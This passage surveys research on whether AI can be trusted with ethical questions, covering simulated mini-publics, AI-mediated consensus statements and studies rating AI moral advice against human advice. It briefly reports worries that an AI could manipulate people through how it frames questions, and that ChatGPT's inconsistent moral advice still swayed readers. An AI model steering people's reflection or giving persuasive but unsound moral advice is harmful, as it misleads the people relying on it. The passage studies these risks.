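Another reason to doubt that success in other fields carries over to ethics is philosophical. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that true things are connected in a "web of truth" that lies don't fit into. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, agrees that such connections help where they exist. A model trained on the fact that Paris is west of Prague can work out that Prague is east of Paris. A detective can use the same kind of connection to expose witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because the story eventually conflicts with something she knows.

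Queloz doubts that truths about value form a web of this kind. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which often conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. Truthfulness can conflict with kindness, and liberty with equality. On this view, the paediatrician may be right that he ought to respect the girl's refusal because it is her life, and also right that he ought to treat her because she may die. He can't do both. Whichever he chooses, the reason he overrides is still a good one, and he has something to regret.

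If Queloz is right, Shulman's tests could reward the wrong habit. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken, so a system with a good record will have learned to drop one of them. A system that does this in ethics would discard something true. It might conclude that the girl's refusal never mattered because the doctors were right to treat her. Standing-to-be-wrong avoids this mistake by requiring doctors to count overriding a refusal as a loss.

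Queloz adds that the less systematic values are, the more often people have to judge for themselves what matters most in a particular situation. An AI adviser can list the considerations and remind the paediatrician of ones he has missed, but he still has to decide what to do.

Many philosophers reject value pluralism. Utilitarians think every conflict comes down to a single value, and Kantians deny that real duties ever conflict. Even if pluralism is true, it doesn't justify every contradiction. A hospital can't follow both a rule that lets a child refuse dialysis and a rule that forbids the refusal. But a pluralist could see the population result above as a clash between things that really matter, while others see it as proof that one of the four principles is mistaken, and no record in physics shows which reading is right.

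### Adding ethical questions to the test

A reader at Forethought suggested that if checkable questions differ from ethical ones in known ways, people should reason carefully about the differences and adjust for them. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the plan should probably also include ethical questions whose answers people are already confident about. If a system's rules lead it to conclude that slavery is acceptable, that is a strong reason to distrust the rules, however well the system forecasts.

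A modern model can pass this test from memory, because its training text includes statements that slavery is wrong. A harder version would use a model trained only on text from before 1750 and check whether its rules lead it to condemn slavery when most of its sources don't. Much less text survives from that period, and some of it already argues against slavery, so a pass might only mean that the model had repeated a minority view. The people setting the test would also have to be right about which answers are correct. Slaveholders were confident that slavery was acceptable, and a test they designed would have favored rules that supported their view.

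The reader proposed judging a method by whether its rules seem plausible, as well as by whether it gives right answers. A rule against believing a claim just because it benefits you is easy to defend before anyone has tested it. Other rules, such as those on how far to trust intuitions about cases, are as controversial as the ethical questions they are supposed to settle.

### The factual parts of an ethical question

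Shulman's plan is most likely to work on the factual claims inside ethical arguments. He points out that opponents of women's rights made false predictions about how society would suffer, and that some argued against letting women into a profession on the grounds that women didn't want to enter it. If that had been true, there would have been no need to keep them out. Defenders of the divine right of kings claimed that God had given monarchs a mandate. Better reasoning about such claims would have weakened the moral conclusions people drew from them.

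The argument over the child's refusal also contains factual claims about how well a nine-year-old understands what dying means, and how many adults whose doctors overrode their refusals in childhood are now glad of it. If an AI system has a good record of predicting the results of surveys and medical studies before anyone runs them, a committee has good reason to take its answers to these questions seriously. If it predicted that 80% of those adults are glad, and a survey confirmed this, the committee members would have learned something important, but they would still have to decide how much the other 20% should count.

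## The view that the test is what people endorse after deliberating

On the fourth view, the right answer to an ethical question is whatever people would settle on after thinking it through, because there may be nothing else for an answer to match. In one form of the view, the test is what people *would* endorse if they reflected well. In the other, it is the verdict that actual people reach after they meet, study the question and argue about it.

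### Philosophy that humans would endorse

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is not writing on its behalf, defends a version of the first form. He starts from the way philosophers often extend a concept from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. AI systems will have to do this too, because advanced AI will change the world and create new cases. One of his examples is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. Two people with the same values could extend them to this case differently and reach different verdicts, perhaps without either making a mistake. People may still want AI to extend their concepts the way they would themselves, even if they can't describe how they do it.

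He therefore wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", the kind humans would endorse on reflection. This philosophy may also be correct in some absolute sense, but the goal makes sense even if moral realism is false.

Carlsmith separates capability from disposition. A system has the capability if it can reason in ways humans would endorse, and the disposition if it actually does. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability, though perhaps later than people need it. A superintelligent system might predict more accurately than the paediatrician what he would conclude about the sixteen-year-old after another year of thought, but still reason in some other way when it advises him. Carlsmith therefore sees disposition as the main challenge.

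He suspects ethics is the hardest case to evaluate. A safety argument for a new technology is also hard to test in advance, but intelligent aliens would probably argue about safety much as humans do, because the technology will either fail or not. Human ways of doing ethics may be peculiar to humans, so a system might not pick them up by learning to reason well about other things. Researchers can also practise judging forecasts on old ones with known outcomes, but they can't do this in ethics.

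Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of good philosophical reasoning in practice, where someone has to extend a principle to a real case. For a hospital, a record of an ethics committee working through its first case of a new kind might be more useful than a treatise on autonomy. He also wants researchers to let AI systems pursue reflective equilibrium in a contained setting and study the views they reach.

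Carlsmith doesn't think people must settle every philosophical question before building advanced AI. They often get such questions wrong, and most of the mistakes don't put humanity permanently on the wrong path. Manipulation worries him more. Like Dai, he points out that an AI system can't always ask people for guidance, because the way it phrases the question could determine their answer. This is a problem for the whole view, because endorsement on reflection is a useful standard only if people can tell reflection from manipulation, and he thinks they understand that distinction poorly.

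### Leike's simulated mini-publics

Since nobody can observe ideal reflection, a practical substitute is a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who study and discuss a question before giving a verdict. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, estimated that a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI systems face millions of questions that involve values, and company staff were mostly deciding them by writing rules for what a chatbot may say. He proposed training a language model to simulate mini-publics, in four steps:

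1. Workers collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should handle a culturally sensitive request. They leave out maths and purely factual questions.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions while researchers record them. Each participant first writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their opinions. An AI assistant prepares a neutral briefing and answers factual questions, so that the participants can concentrate on values.
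3. Developers train a model to deliberate as each participant did, given that participant's background.
4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, and a fixed rule combines their conclusions into one answer.

Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT reply that a user could press to object. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public, and the user could read the discussion or join in. He calculated that one dollar would pay for dozens of hours of simulated deliberation at 2023 prices.

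The rule in the fourth step can decide the result. Suppose 70 simulated citizens mildly prefer a fixed age for binding refusals, and 30 strongly prefer to look at what each child understands. A majority vote chooses the fixed age. Another rule on Leike's list is quadratic voting, in which each person has a budget of credits and casting n votes uses n² credits. If each of the 70 spends one credit and each of the 30 spends nine, the majority casts 70 votes and the minority casts 90 (three each), so the minority wins. Real voters might secretly trade votes under this system, but developers can prevent simulated voters from doing so.

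Developers could test the simulation by asking the original participants how well the model represents them, or by comparing its decisions with those of real mini-publics. Leike thinks the second test comes closer to what matters, but it is also more expensive because it requires running them.

The proposal has a weakness with new answers. It is meant to represent the values people hold now, so if people change their minds, developers have to record new deliberations and train the model again. Leike acknowledges that this limits moral progress to the pace at which people make it. He would like the simulated citizens to be better informed and more thoughtful than real ones, but education tends to change people's values, and he leaves open how to improve the citizens' thinking without changing what they care about. He also warns that the model may do worse on unfamiliar questions and very unusual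 views, the cases where a committee with a new answer would most want help.

### How far opinions move

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to measure how discussion affects people's opinions. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, question experts and take the survey again.

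In September 2019, more than 500 registered American voters met in Texas for a long weekend of deliberation. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to come back legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. These were some of the largest changes, and typical opinions moved less, but they show that people can give very different answers to the same question before and after they discuss it.

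About a year later, the participants differed from a comparison group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted, apparently because deliberation had made them more engaged in politics. This is evidence of a lasting effect on behaviour, but it doesn't establish that people kept the policy opinions they held when they left Texas.

### Consensus statements written by AI

AI can also help real people deliberate. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a DeepMind model to write statements that a divided group would accept. In total, 3,211 people in Britain, placed in small groups, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The model drafted 16 statements from a group's opinions. A second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft,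 and the system chose the draft with the best combined score.

The researchers used a family of formulas to combine the predictions:

W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is one member's predicted agreement, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so W is instead the geometric mean of the scores (for five people, the fifth root of their product).

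Suppose four members of a five-person committee love statement A and the fifth hates it, while all five mildly like statement B:

| Rule | A (scores 7, 7, 7, 7, 1) | B (scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Fifth root of the product (α = 1) | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Lowest score (α = ∞) | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The average favours A, and the other two rules favour B. But in the experiments, changing the rule did not reliably affect how much people agreed with the winning statements.

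More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the chosen statements to those from the same model without special training. They preferred their favourite AI statement to their favourite opinion by another group member 65% of the time, though the members hadn't been trying to write something everyone could accept. In 41% of cases where a question divided a group, the system found a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

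Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It added a round of criticism:

1. Each member, usually one of five, privately writes an opinion.
2. The system drafts statements, and the members rank them.
3. Each member privately criticises the winning statement.
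4. The system writes revised statements, and the members rank those.

In each of 75 groups, the system competed against a human mediator, a group member who had some training and was promised a bonus for winning. Members preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but members still agreed more with the system's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Professional mediators might have done better.

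Members' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. Agreement didn't change in a comparison condition where people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation.

Finally, the researchers recruited 200 people who were representative of the British population for an online citizens' assembly. The participants met for an hour a week for three weeks and considered nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five:

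| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that the system was pushing people in these directions. They measured opinions only immediately before and after the sessions, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted. The assembly also heard no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so if a group starts with bad information, its final statement may repeat that information, however well written it is.

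Later work has tried to reduce the time deliberation takes. *Habermolt* (2026) credits AI mediators with combining hundreds or thousands of opinions, but points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people time, but a person who sends a representative may never have the experience that changed minds in Texas.

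### Groups that are wrong together

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, adding people to a group makes its majority vote more reliable if each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. The majority in a group of five is then right 68% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, those figures fall to 32% and 2%.

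Deliberation can give people information and arguments that make them more likely to be right. It also makes their judgments less independent, and it can strengthen the opinion that was already more popular. In the main experiments of Tessler and colleagues, the side that started in the majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority side did so in 20% to 26%. If most members of a committee start out wrong about children's refusals, a friendly discussion could easily leave more of them wrong.

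Groups can also correct one prejudice of their time and keep another. In 1957, after three years of deliberation, a British government committee recommended that sex between men in private should no longer be a crime, ten years before Parliament changed the law in England and Wales. But it also recommended an age of consent of 21, five years higher than the age for sex between men and women. Most people in Britain today would say the committee didn't go far enough.

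People who think an answer is correct only if a real group endorses it can't call this an error without appealing to some better deliberation. That moves them from the second form of the view back to the first, in which a real group's verdict is only evidence of what people would endorse under better conditions.

### Those who are not in the room

A mini-public can't include everyone its topic affects, such as pigs when the topic is medical experiments or people who will be born in 2150 when it is nuclear waste. Even the child whose refusal is at issue would probably be missing, since the British experiments recruited only adults.

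Leaving people out matters even when the group has a lot in common. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the drafting without telling anyone. Those members' agreement with the resulting statements was about half a point lower than the others' on a seven-point scale. They rated the quality of the statements about as highly as everyone else, so a statement can seem well made to people whose views it leaves out. Unlike pigs, those people could at least say that they disagreed.

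A mini-public can appoint someone to speak for an absent party, such as a vet for the pigs. The members can then hear about the animals' pain, but they still have to decide how much it counts, and they all belong to the species that benefits from the experiments. A model could instead simulate the absent party, and Leike points out that this could include people from groups too small to appear in any real panel, or even groups that don't exist. But he also wants developers to keep checking simulated verdicts against real people with the same backgrounds. Nobody can run that check for someone born in 2150, so a simulation of that person would reflect living people's guess about what he or she will want.

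### Groups that settle on different answers

Two mini-publics could study the same evidence under the same rules and still disagree about the sixteen-year-old who refuses a third round of chemotherapy. Carlsmith accepts that different people might extend their values differently even after ideal reflection. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to asking whom an AI system should be aligned with. He assumes the answer is some human or set of humans, but takes no further position on either question.

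This leaves the first form of the view incomplete. If a religious community and a secular one would reach opposite answers after deliberating, "what humans would endorse" doesn't describe a single answer. A defender could accept that each answer is correct for the people who would endorse it. That works for questions the two communities can settle separately, but it doesn't help a hospital that treats children from both.

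Running several groups at least shows how serious the problem is. In the British assembly, the consistent movement on prison numbers is some evidence that discussion moves British people in one direction on that question, but on four of the nine questions there was no clear common movement. Leike proposes a similar check for simulations, changing the mix of citizens to see how much the verdict changes. If nine of ten differently composed groups accept standing-to-be-wrong, its success probably doesn't depend on who was invited. If five accept it and five reject it, the committee should look at what divides the groups before it counts any one group's vote as a verdict.

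### How consensus can lose the new idea

Leaving out whatever people might object to can help a statement win agreement. In an example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the more divisive questions, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. Two thought the limits were mostly fine, and the third wanted them lower to reduce pollution and deaths. The AI wrote that the current limits were appropriate, but that enforcement should be stricter and people should be taught about the effects of driving too fast. It dropped the third person's main demand and replaced it with driver education, which none of the three had mentioned and few people would oppose.

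Standing-to-be-wrong could disappear in the same way. If a system were asked to reconcile a committee that disagreed about the idea, it might write that children deserve to be heard and that doctors should explain their decisions with care. Every member could sign that statement without having judged the idea.

Tessler and colleagues placed each statement on a scale from full support for a proposal to full opposition, and found that 96% of the statements fell between the most extreme opinions in the group. This is a good result for a mediator, but it is ambiguous for someone looking for new answers. A statement can take a moderate position on that scale and still contain an idea that nobody in the group had thought of, which the measurement doesn't capture.

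The system takes dissenters into account. The minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the ones revised after everyone had criticised the first version. Leike also hopes that AI will suggest compromises people hadn't thought of or had dismissed too quickly. The tablet that spares a frightened child her injections is one such compromise.

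*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more fundamental objection from a critic named Volpe, who argues that Habermas never held that deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of their views. Describing disagreement seems the better use of the system when someone has proposed a new answer. A committee could put the answer to the group in its original wording, ask for the strongest objections, and have the AI system report who accepts it, who doesn't and why.

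### Whether a simulation can stand in for a group

Even a very accurate simulation of a mini-public might lack what gives a real one its authority. On many accounts of democracy, people have reason to accept a decision they dislike partly because of how others reached it. They could have taken part, or someone like them did, and the people who decided had to listen to objections and can explain themselves afterwards. Suppose a simulated group approves a hospital's new policy on refusals, and a real group would have approved it too. A mother who objects could ask a member of the real group what changed his mind, but in the simulation nobody changed their mind or made the decision. Leike concedes much of this. He lists unclear responsibility among the drawbacks of his proposal, and he considers it a serious disadvantage that people don't actually take part and would have to rely on technology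 most of them don't understand.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that the simulation may not be accurate either. Much of the value of deliberation comes from people who see a question differently and learn from each other. The paper concludes that current language models don't bring this diversity to a discussion or learn to integrate it when prompted to deliberate. In a pilot test, giving the models different personas didn't reproduce how human groups deliberate. The paper also cites evidence that simulated debaters tend to drift towards the model's own baseline opinions. It therefore treats simulated democracy as different in kind from real democracy, rather than as a rough copy that better models will gradually improve.

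Leike replies to the argument about authority that he never meant to replace real groups. He wants humans to take part in every important decision, and offers simulation as a cheap approximation for the millions of small ones that companies would otherwise make alone. The evidence about personas doesn't fully test his proposal, because he would train the model on recordings of real people deliberating instead of just telling it whom to imitate. That training might preserve more of the differences between people, but the simulations would have to be compared with real mini-publics to find out.

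Companies might also design real deliberation to suit themselves. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the projects and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the tech industry. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* warns that deliberation among people chosen by lot is only one part of a healthy democracy.

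The objection about authority has less force when the committee only wants to know whether an answer is worth considering. A forecast of what a mini-public would think doesn't need anyone's consent, just as an opinion poll doesn't need the authority of an election. If the simulation has a good record of matching real groups, a hospital could use it to choose which three of fifty proposed policies to put before a real mini-public. The hospital would also have to include a few policies that the simulation had screened out, or it would never find out whether real people would have come to accept them.

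## How well crowd workers and ethicists judge AI answers

A hospital with fifty AI-written policies could pay people to rate them instead of simulating a mini-public. Several research teams have asked online workers, students and ethics experts to rate AI answers to ethical questions, usually alongside answers written by people. The AI answers have generally been rated at least as highly.

How much the ratings prove depends on whether the judges were rating how good an answer sounds, how useful it is, or whether it is right. An answer can have any of these qualities without the others. Suppose an AI system writes to the parents of a child who refuses treatment. The letter might sound good because it is calm and well organised. It might be useful because it suggests something they can try before the next appointment. It might also be right about whether the child's refusal should count.

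### New options for moral dilemmas

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, came closest to testing new answers, because they had AI systems propose options instead of choosing between given ones. They started with 307 two-option dilemmas. About half came from film plots, and in the rest an AI system faced the dilemma, for example in a hospital or a school.

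Writers then added two more options of about 25 words each. A *compromise* keeps something important from both original options and includes a rule for trading them off. A *reframed* option changes the problem, perhaps by introducing a new principle or a person nobody had considered. By these definitions, treating a child for two weeks and then honouring her refusal is a compromise, and standing-to-be-wrong is a reframed option.

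Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote new options for 164 of the dilemmas. Thirteen AI models did the same, and the researchers chose three of them for comparison with the human writers. Three groups of judges took part:

- **Online workers.** Sixty-one people with at least a bachelor's degree compared options two at a time.
- **Skilled writers.** People who had done well at writing options scored them on a checklist. It asked whether an option was feasible given the law, the deadline and the people whose cooperation it needed. For compromises, it also asked whether both sides' aims kept real weight. For reframed options, it asked whether the principle was new and whether the option dealt with the cause of the conflict.
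- **Philosophers.** Three specialists with graduate-level training wrote an ethical checklist and applied it to the reframed options. Five questions came from duty-based ethics, four from utilitarianism and five from virtue ethics. One asked whether the option disregards the choices of the people involved, and another whether it does more good than the alternatives.

The researchers scored each checklist answer 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no, then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the main results for reframed options. In the first three rows, 50 would mean that a source won half its comparisons.

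| Measure | Human writers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers: overall preference | 23.7 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| Online workers: moral acceptability | 27.5 | 65.5 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Online workers: feasibility | 43.0 | 43.8 | 59.3 | 33.8 |
| Skilled writers: new principle | 66.5 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Philosophers: duty-based ethics | 76.9 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
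| Philosophers: utilitarianism | 73.8 | 85.0 | 77.1 | 80.9 |
| Philosophers: virtue ethics | 72.7 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 83.2 |

The AI models also beat the human writers on compromises, winning 57% to 58% of their comparisons, while the humans won 29%. Online workers liked GPT-5's reframed options best overall, but these weren't the most practical, and the workers rated them barely more feasible than the human ones.

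The online workers' ranking of the four sources on moral acceptability matches the ranking by the philosophers' average scores. This is mildly encouraging for projects that can't afford to hire philosophers. But the comparison covers only four averages, two of them nearly tied, so it doesn't show that the two groups would agree about a particular option.

The philosophers' scores cover only three of the thirteen models because detailed ethical scoring is expensive. Each option needed 28 ratings, since two philosophers each answered 14 questions about it. With 80 options from each of the three models and 80 from the human writers, that came to 8,960 ratings. Including the other ten models would have raised the total to 31,360. The philosophers earned about $22 an hour, and a hospital's ethicists would probably cost more.

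The human writers were also fairly easy to beat. They weren't required to have training in ethics, and they had roughly four minutes per option, since a typical session covered at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours. An experienced ethicist with a week to think might have done much better.

The ethical checklist comes closer than the preference votes to measuring whether an answer is right, but it could give high scores to answers that merely avoid offending anyone. "Refer the case to an independent panel" might score well because it breaks no obvious duty, probably does some good and isn't extreme, yet it doesn't settle whether the child's refusal counts. GPT-5's lowest score on the fourteen questions, 75.6, was for whether its option did more good than the alternatives, which is close to asking whether it was the best option.

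In a separate test, people chose between the two original options and two new ones. A new option won in 60% of the dilemmas where a human had written the new options and 62% of those where GPT-5 had. AI judges chose the new options 41% of the time when a human had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The human and AI options were for different dilemmas, so the AI judges' gap may not be favouritism, but it is a good reason to keep people among the judges.

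### AI advice compared with a newspaper ethicist's

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's replies to twenty letters with those of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who had answered them in his New York Times column, The Ethicist. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's earlier answers so that it could imitate his style. The newspaper published all twenty letters after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised his replies.

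The judges were 100 online workers, 69 business students at the Wharton School and 17 experts. The researchers had recruited the experts from a panel of academics and clergy. Some judges rated single replies from 1 to 7 for usefulness, without knowing who had written them. Replies by GPT-4 averaged 0.11 points more than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be chance. The other judges saw both replies and picked the more useful one:

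| Judges | Share of choices that favoured GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 59.6% |
| Experts | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the online workers' preference was statistically clear. The experts' figure comes from eleven people who made 110 choices in total. It is compatible with a typical expert preferring GPT-4 anywhere from about 34% to 75% of the time, so it can't show that the two advisers are equally good.

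The experts also worked quickly. Those who compared replies took a median of 39 minutes, according to *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, the first version of Terwiesch and Meincke's study. Each expert judged about ten letters, so they spent roughly four minutes reading a letter and two replies and then choosing between them. At that speed, an expert could easily miss a subtle mistake.

A second experiment tested whether people would accept the advice. Before reading any, participants preferred an AI adviser for 27% of the letters. Another group read both replies, labeled by author, and found GPT-4's more useful 47% of the time. Without the labels, that rose to 54%. The first two figures measure slightly different things, but the last two differ only in the labels, so knowing the source lowered the preference for GPT-4's replies by about seven percentage points.

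On four of the twenty letters, people liked the AI option less after reading its advice. These letters were less emotional than the others, and one was about moving unattended beach gear. Appiah gave clear instructions in his replies to them, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. That seems a sensible reason to prefer Appiah's replies if the question is which are more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their judges rated the substance of the advice and the quality of the writing together.

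Other researchers found a clearer preference for AI. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) showed 404 people ChatGPT's and columnists' replies to questions from ten advice columns. People found ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete and empathetic. Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 online evaluators compare GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's. According to Scientific American, they rated the AI advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct".

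The online workers who evaluated replies in Dillion's study did at least consider correctness, but they could report only whether a reply seemed correct to them. The researchers had no independent way to check, so Appiah could have been right about a letter even if most of the workers disagreed with him.

### Explanations of why an act is wrong

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 American adults to compare GPT-4's explanations of why ten acts were or weren't wrong with philosophy students' explanations. The researchers had picked the best explanation of each act from those written by 68 students. They didn't tell participants that a computer had written half the explanations, and only seven guessed.

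They usually preferred GPT-4's explanations. Across the ten pairs, they picked GPT-4's explanation as the more intelligent one about three more times than the student's, on average. GPT-4 led by about two pairs on agreement and one and a half on trustworthiness, and there was no difference on compassion.

These acts did not raise open ethical questions. One was robbing a stranger at gunpoint, and another was wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Both explanations of the robbery called it wrong. The student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent person to feed his addiction, and GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Because the verdicts were the same, someone who preferred GPT-4's answer here was judging the explanation.

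After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, 80% of participants identified the computer's explanation in more than half the pairs. Most of them said word choice and length had helped, and GPT-4's explanations were about a quarter longer on average. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the AI's higher ratings to its style. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content are hard to separate, because people use wording to work out what an explanation means.

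*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) measured whether people agreed with an answer rather than how good they thought it was. Its 153 judges read verdicts and justifications by humans and by two older models from the GPT-3.5 family. When a dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, the judges agreed more with the AI answers than with the human ones. But they tended to agree less with answers they believed came from AI, whether or not AI had written them.

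The agreement score combined the verdict with the justification. The newer of the two models endorsed direct harm less often than people did, so the judges may have liked its verdicts more than its justifications. A committee could avoid this confusion by asking judges to rate the verdict and the justification separately.

### Research ethics cases

In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 196 cases, mostly about research ethics, each with an expert's opinion. Their experiments used 51 of them, on subjects such as authorship, animal research and informed consent. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely an AI system's analysis resembled the expert's.

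People were involved only indirectly. The researchers ranked ten AI answers by hand, then chose the automatic similarity measures that came closest to their ranking. These included measures of shared wording and of similar meaning. They ranked another twenty answers to help decide how much weight to give each measure.

The four models scored from 0.41 to 0.45 overall and did worst on proposed solutions, where they scored from 0.25 to 0.30. Four people without expertise also wrote much shorter answers to each case. Their answers shared less wording with the experts' answers than the AI answers did, but were about as close in meaning.

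These scores measure how closely an answer resembles one expert's opinion, not whether it sounds good, is useful or is right. A sensible solution can score badly just for differing from the expert's, a weakness that led Bang and colleagues to rely on human judges.

### When a good rating says little about correctness

Some evidence suggests that readers can find moral advice convincing even when it is unreliable. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether to sacrifice one life to save five, changing only the wording. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some replies and against it in others. The two recommendations can't both be right, yet the advice influenced readers' judgments.

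Maximilian Maier, who studies biases in AI moral advice, told PsyPost that the advice can seem compelling without being sound. His team found that AI models systematically favor one of the answers "yes" and "no" over the other, a bias people don't share. Judges can't detect this bias from a single reply; they would have to compare replies to differently worded versions of the same question.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested whether ordinary readers notice flaws that experts see. It covers a neighbouring field, advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Experts had marked some AI replies as perfect and others as imperfect. Participants rated how confident they would feel about following each reply and how difficult it would be, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds. A real difference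 may have been too small to detect, but a hospital shouldn't assume that patients will notice flaws in a reassuring leaflet.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people read 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences spelled out. They agreed more on whether an act would benefit the person described than on which action to take. Agreement was measured with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 for the first question and about 0.32 to 0.36 for the second. At a kappa of 0.3, two people choosing between two actions agree about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% if they guessed.

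Agreement is much higher on some other moral questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.755 among human judges on a set that includes questions of commonsense morality. So a committee can't assume that a reliability figure from easy cases holds for the child's refusal.

### Whether ethicists have better moral judgment

If ethicists were much better than other people at telling right from wrong, the hospital could ask a few of them. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals to build artificial moral experts similarly assume moral expertise is possible, which is disputed.

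Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested one part of this expertise, the ability to ignore irrelevant features of a case. In a 2012 study, they gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of short moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. This is troubling for reflective equilibrium. A person who uses a principle to correct unstable judgments may have accepted it because of those same judgments.

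In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection makes philosophers' judgments less sensitive to the order of the cases and to framing, such as whether the same choice is described in terms of lives saved or deaths. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce either effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected.

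These experiments used brief scenarios, and a short delay is very different from a year on an ethics committee. Order and wording were also only part of what influenced the philosophers' judgments, so the results don't show that those judgments are arbitrary. But they give a committee reason to vary the order in which its ethicists read the cases.

Philosophers also disagree with each other. In a 2020 survey of about 1,800 philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 32% accepted or leaned towards duty-based ethics, 31% towards consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism) and 37% towards virtue ethics. If exactly one of these is correct, most philosophers don't accept it. About 56% would not push someone off a footbridge to save five people, and 22% would.

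The choice of ethicist can decide the result. MedEthEx, an early program for giving ethical advice to doctors, learned from a medical ethicist who scored possible responses to cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. Her scores covered four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that the program needed one verdict per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A hospital that used it would get an approximation of one ethicist's opinion, and another ethicist might have trained it to give the opposite advice.

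### What philosophical training does help with

Defenders of experts usually argue that their skill lies in examining arguments. An ethicist may be no better than a nurse at judging whether to override a sixteen-year-old's decision, but she is more likely to recognise an argument that critics refuted decades ago. In Cooper and colleagues' work, graders could agree on how strong a critique was while disagreeing about its conclusion, which supports this defence.

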